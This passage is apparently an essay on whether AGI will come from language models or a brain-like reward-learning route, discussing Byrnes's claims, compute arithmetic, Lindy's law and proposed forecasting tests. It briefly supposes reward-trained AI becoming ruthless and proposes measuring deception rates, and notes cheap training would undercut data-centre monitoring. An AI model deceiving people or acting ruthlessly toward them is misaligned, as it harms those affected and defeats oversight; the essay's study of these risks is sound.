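| MuZero | 1 | ½, during training | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| Human brain | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| Imagined hybrid | 1 (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 (3) |

On the looser reading, the hybrid counts as more brain-like than the brain, because its weights certainly started out random and the cortex's wiring may not have. On the stricter reading, it counts as less brain-like than a program that plays board games. So simply counting features can't settle the question, even if everyone accepts the scores.

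Suppose instead that a judge has to name the winning route and must pick one rule:

| Rule | How it applies to the hybrid | Which route won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Attention does most of the mixing | Language-model |
| Main source of ability | Mostly text, by Byrnes's measure | Language-model, but disputable |
| Actor-critic model-based RL | It has an actor, a critic and a world model | Brain-like |
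| Whole package | It learned by imitation | Not brain-like, perhaps neither |

The second rule comes from *Foom & Doom 2*, where Byrnes asks why an AI produced a particular skilful output. He answers that a 2025 language model produced it because a person would have done so in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like AGI would produce it as part of a plan that it wanted to carry out because of its past and present rewards.

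Both answers would be partly true of the hybrid. Suppose its chance of success was 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with random weights, one in a trillion after pretraining, and 50% after years of learning from reward. On Byrnes's measure of how far each stage raises the odds, text contributes 292 bits and the later learning 39, so text gets 88% of the credit. But without the later learning the company would almost certainly have failed, so an investor might give that stage nearly all the credit. The Shapley value, game theorists' standard way to split a joint gain, averages what each part adds over every possible order of adding the parts. If either part alone would almost always fail, whichever comes second appears to add the whole 50%, so each gets half the credit. Nothing about the machine determines which of these measures is right.

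The fourth rule excludes the hybrid because Byrnes writes that brain-like AGI involves "no imitative learning whatsoever". Whether language-model-based AGI then comes first depends on whether everything outside his package counts as language-model-based. If the engineers replaced attention with Mamba throughout, the architecture rule would give the opposite answer, but the other three rules would give the same answers as before.

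### What the distinction is good for

Fuzzy categories can be useful. The platypus is a mammal that lays eggs, so "gives birth to live young" is a poor definition of a mammal. But someone who finds an unfamiliar animal with fur can still predict that it makes milk and keeps its body warm, because these features usually occur together. The best defence of Byrnes's distinction is similarly that it doesn't need to sort every case if knowing some of a system's features lets people predict the rest of its behaviour.

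Mammals share their features largely because they inherited them from common ancestors. If Byrnes is right about vertebrate brains, they share their features for the same reason. Engineers don't inherit a design's features all together, and they have already added adapters and reward functions to language models one at a time. A better reason to expect the features to occur together in machines is that a system with no human behaviour to copy must get its purposes from reward and find out for itself what works, and it will need far fewer trials if it can predict the results of its actions.

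Byrnes draws three large predictions from the brain-like route.

**Very little training compute.** He expects human-level AGI to need less than a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could finish in

2 × 10²² / (10 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

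If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and watching the largest data centres would help only slightly.

Progress on brain-like AGI could look sudden. A language model becomes useful while it is still mediocre, because text gives it human knowledge at the start. A brain-like system would have to learn without that head start, so most of the research would come before the results impressed anyone. Byrnes thinks that whatever brought it to human level would take it further with little extra work, as happened with AlphaZero. He guesses that getting from a system clearly relevant to AGI to one far beyond human ability would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, done over two years at most.

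*Foom & Doom 2* uses a man queueing for ice cream to illustrate how motives come from reward. An observer without social drives learns that people who queue get ice cream. This doesn't make the observer want to queue unless it already wants ice cream, nor does it make the observer want to treat the man well. A pretrained language model, by contrast, picks up people's habits along with their knowledge. Byrnes therefore expects a brain-like AGI to be ruthless unless someone designs a reward function that makes it value kindness for its own sake.

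These predictions depend on different properties. MuZero has most of the four features but doesn't achieve general intelligence with little compute, so the list of features gives the first prediction little support. That prediction depends on an undiscovered algorithm in the cortex. The second depends on the absence of imitation. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that developers can add imitation to nearly any method, and could combine a new method with existing language models, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes replied that a person who reflexively repeated whatever she heard would learn less well, and that a mixture would probably be no better than a language model. That may be true of reflexive copying, but engineers could train a system on human text first and then let reward override what it learned, much as DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games before using reinforcement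 learning.

The prediction about motives is the most useful of the three because it comes in degrees. Byrnes says people should worry more about language models if reinforcement learning grows, so he can apply the prediction to the hybrid without deciding how to classify it. Others who study the brain share the concern. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous", and that starting from human text may have helped the world avoid that danger.

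### A language model with additions

Many researchers expect the first AGI to be roughly a language model plus a few breakthroughs, which those nine Manifold traders also thought most likely. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. He has named continual learning and better memory among the gaps and expects large foundation models to be a key component of the final system.

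Neuroscience can lead to the same conclusion. A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, told Byrnes that the cortex, like a transformer, seems to build a large predictive model of the world. The reader thought language models lack an equivalent of the regions below the cortex, so AGI would be a language model with "some extra stuff stapled" on. Byrnes similarly pictures the brain as a big learner in the cortex and other parts that steer it, but the two disagree about whether engineers have already built something close enough to that learner. If engineers have, adding the missing parts to a language model is the brain-like route.

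Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that the choice between routes matters less for timing than people assume. Alexander lists the discoveries behind current models, including deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chain of thought in 2024. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years will probably last about as long again. In a common version,

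P(still waiting after t more years) = a / (a + t)

The chance that the next advance has arrived reaches 25% when t = a/3 and 50% when t = a. The transformer is nine years old in 2026, so for another advance as big, the chance reaches 25% after three years and 50% after nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, it reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after 16. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore still take seriously the possibility that it comes soon.

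Alexander adds that the slow part of the last transition was scaling up, and companies now have the computers. As long as language models keep improving with scale, the companies have little reason to pursue other approaches. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the alternatives they already have, and then progress from wherever language models left off.

His argument is a good one against complacency but weaker as a forecast, because the answer depends on which discoveries count as paradigms. Counting from chain of thought gives a median wait of two years, while counting from the multilayer networks of 1967 gives 59. Readers also asked why paradigms should obey Lindy's law, and pointed out that companies designed their chips for the arithmetic transformers need, so a very different algorithm might run badly on them.

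Byrnes would reject the last step of the argument. A successor can start where language models stop only if it inherits what they know. If it begins with random weights, it will be worse than a language model at almost everything until shortly before it is better, and that moment can't be predicted from the trend in language models. Marblestone mentions that language models might invent their own successor, although he doubts they will do so soon. In that case both routes would have contributed, since language models would have done the research that produced brain-like AGI.

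### Questions with a date and a test

Byrnes's analogy with early flight is also about forecasting. People in 1870 who guessed that flying machines would resemble birds, airships or neither would all have been partly right, since the Wright brothers borrowed from both and added much that was new. Nobody could have settled a bet on "birds or airships first?" without an argument. But the *Daily Mail*'s £1,000 prize for the first aeroplane flight across the English Channel had a clear winner, Louis Blériot, who made the crossing on 25 July 1909.

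Forecasters have started to write AI questions in this way. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* is based on a wager between two researchers about whether a transformer-like model will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. It stood at 64% in April 2026. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* replaces the word AGI with a score averaged over ten areas of ability, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 58%. Neither question separates the routes, but the same approach can test the claims that people attach to them:

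| Event and deadline | Test | What it would tell a forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2028, a language model learns linear algebra from its context window | No linear algebra in training; weights fixed; 80% of an ordinary model's score on hard new problems | Success would undercut the case that learning must change the weights |
| By the end of 2030, a system that has never trained on human text or demonstrations does well at unfamiliar games | At least 60% on ARC-AGI-3 | Success would show that learning from reward alone is catching up |
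| By the end of 2030, a cheap training run matches GPT-4 | At most 2 × 10²² operations, including any spent on AI-written training text; tests chosen in advance | Success would support Byrnes on compute and weaken plans that rely on monitoring data centres |
| By the end of 2035, one line of systems goes from weak to expert within two years | From below 27% to above 95% on the Hendrycks score, with no pretraining on human text | Success would support sudden progress; a slow climb would count against it |
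| By the end of 2027, a developer publishes a comparison of one model under different amounts of reward training | Reinforcement learning at 1%, 10% and 100% of pretraining compute; rates of deception in situations the model doesn't recognise as tests | A steady rise would suggest that motives shift towards reward by degrees |

The details matter because traders will look for gaps. Under Manifold's *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?*, someone had to ask whether "scaling" allowed reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. Both were allowed, so the question covers most of what AI companies do. Developers may also keep their methods secret. A trader on the language-model question expected this of the first company to build a very general model, so a good test should require the developer to disclose the model's design and training or outsiders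 to repeat the result.

Separate questions also let people disagree more precisely. Someone could think that heavy reward training will make AI ruthless, doubt that AGI will ever fit on ten chips, and have no opinion on whether a transformer will be involved. They couldn't express that combination of views by betting on which route comes first. The linear algebra test is the most practical one to start with because it needs only one carefully filtered pretraining run and some textbooks, and people don't have to agree on what AGI is to run it.
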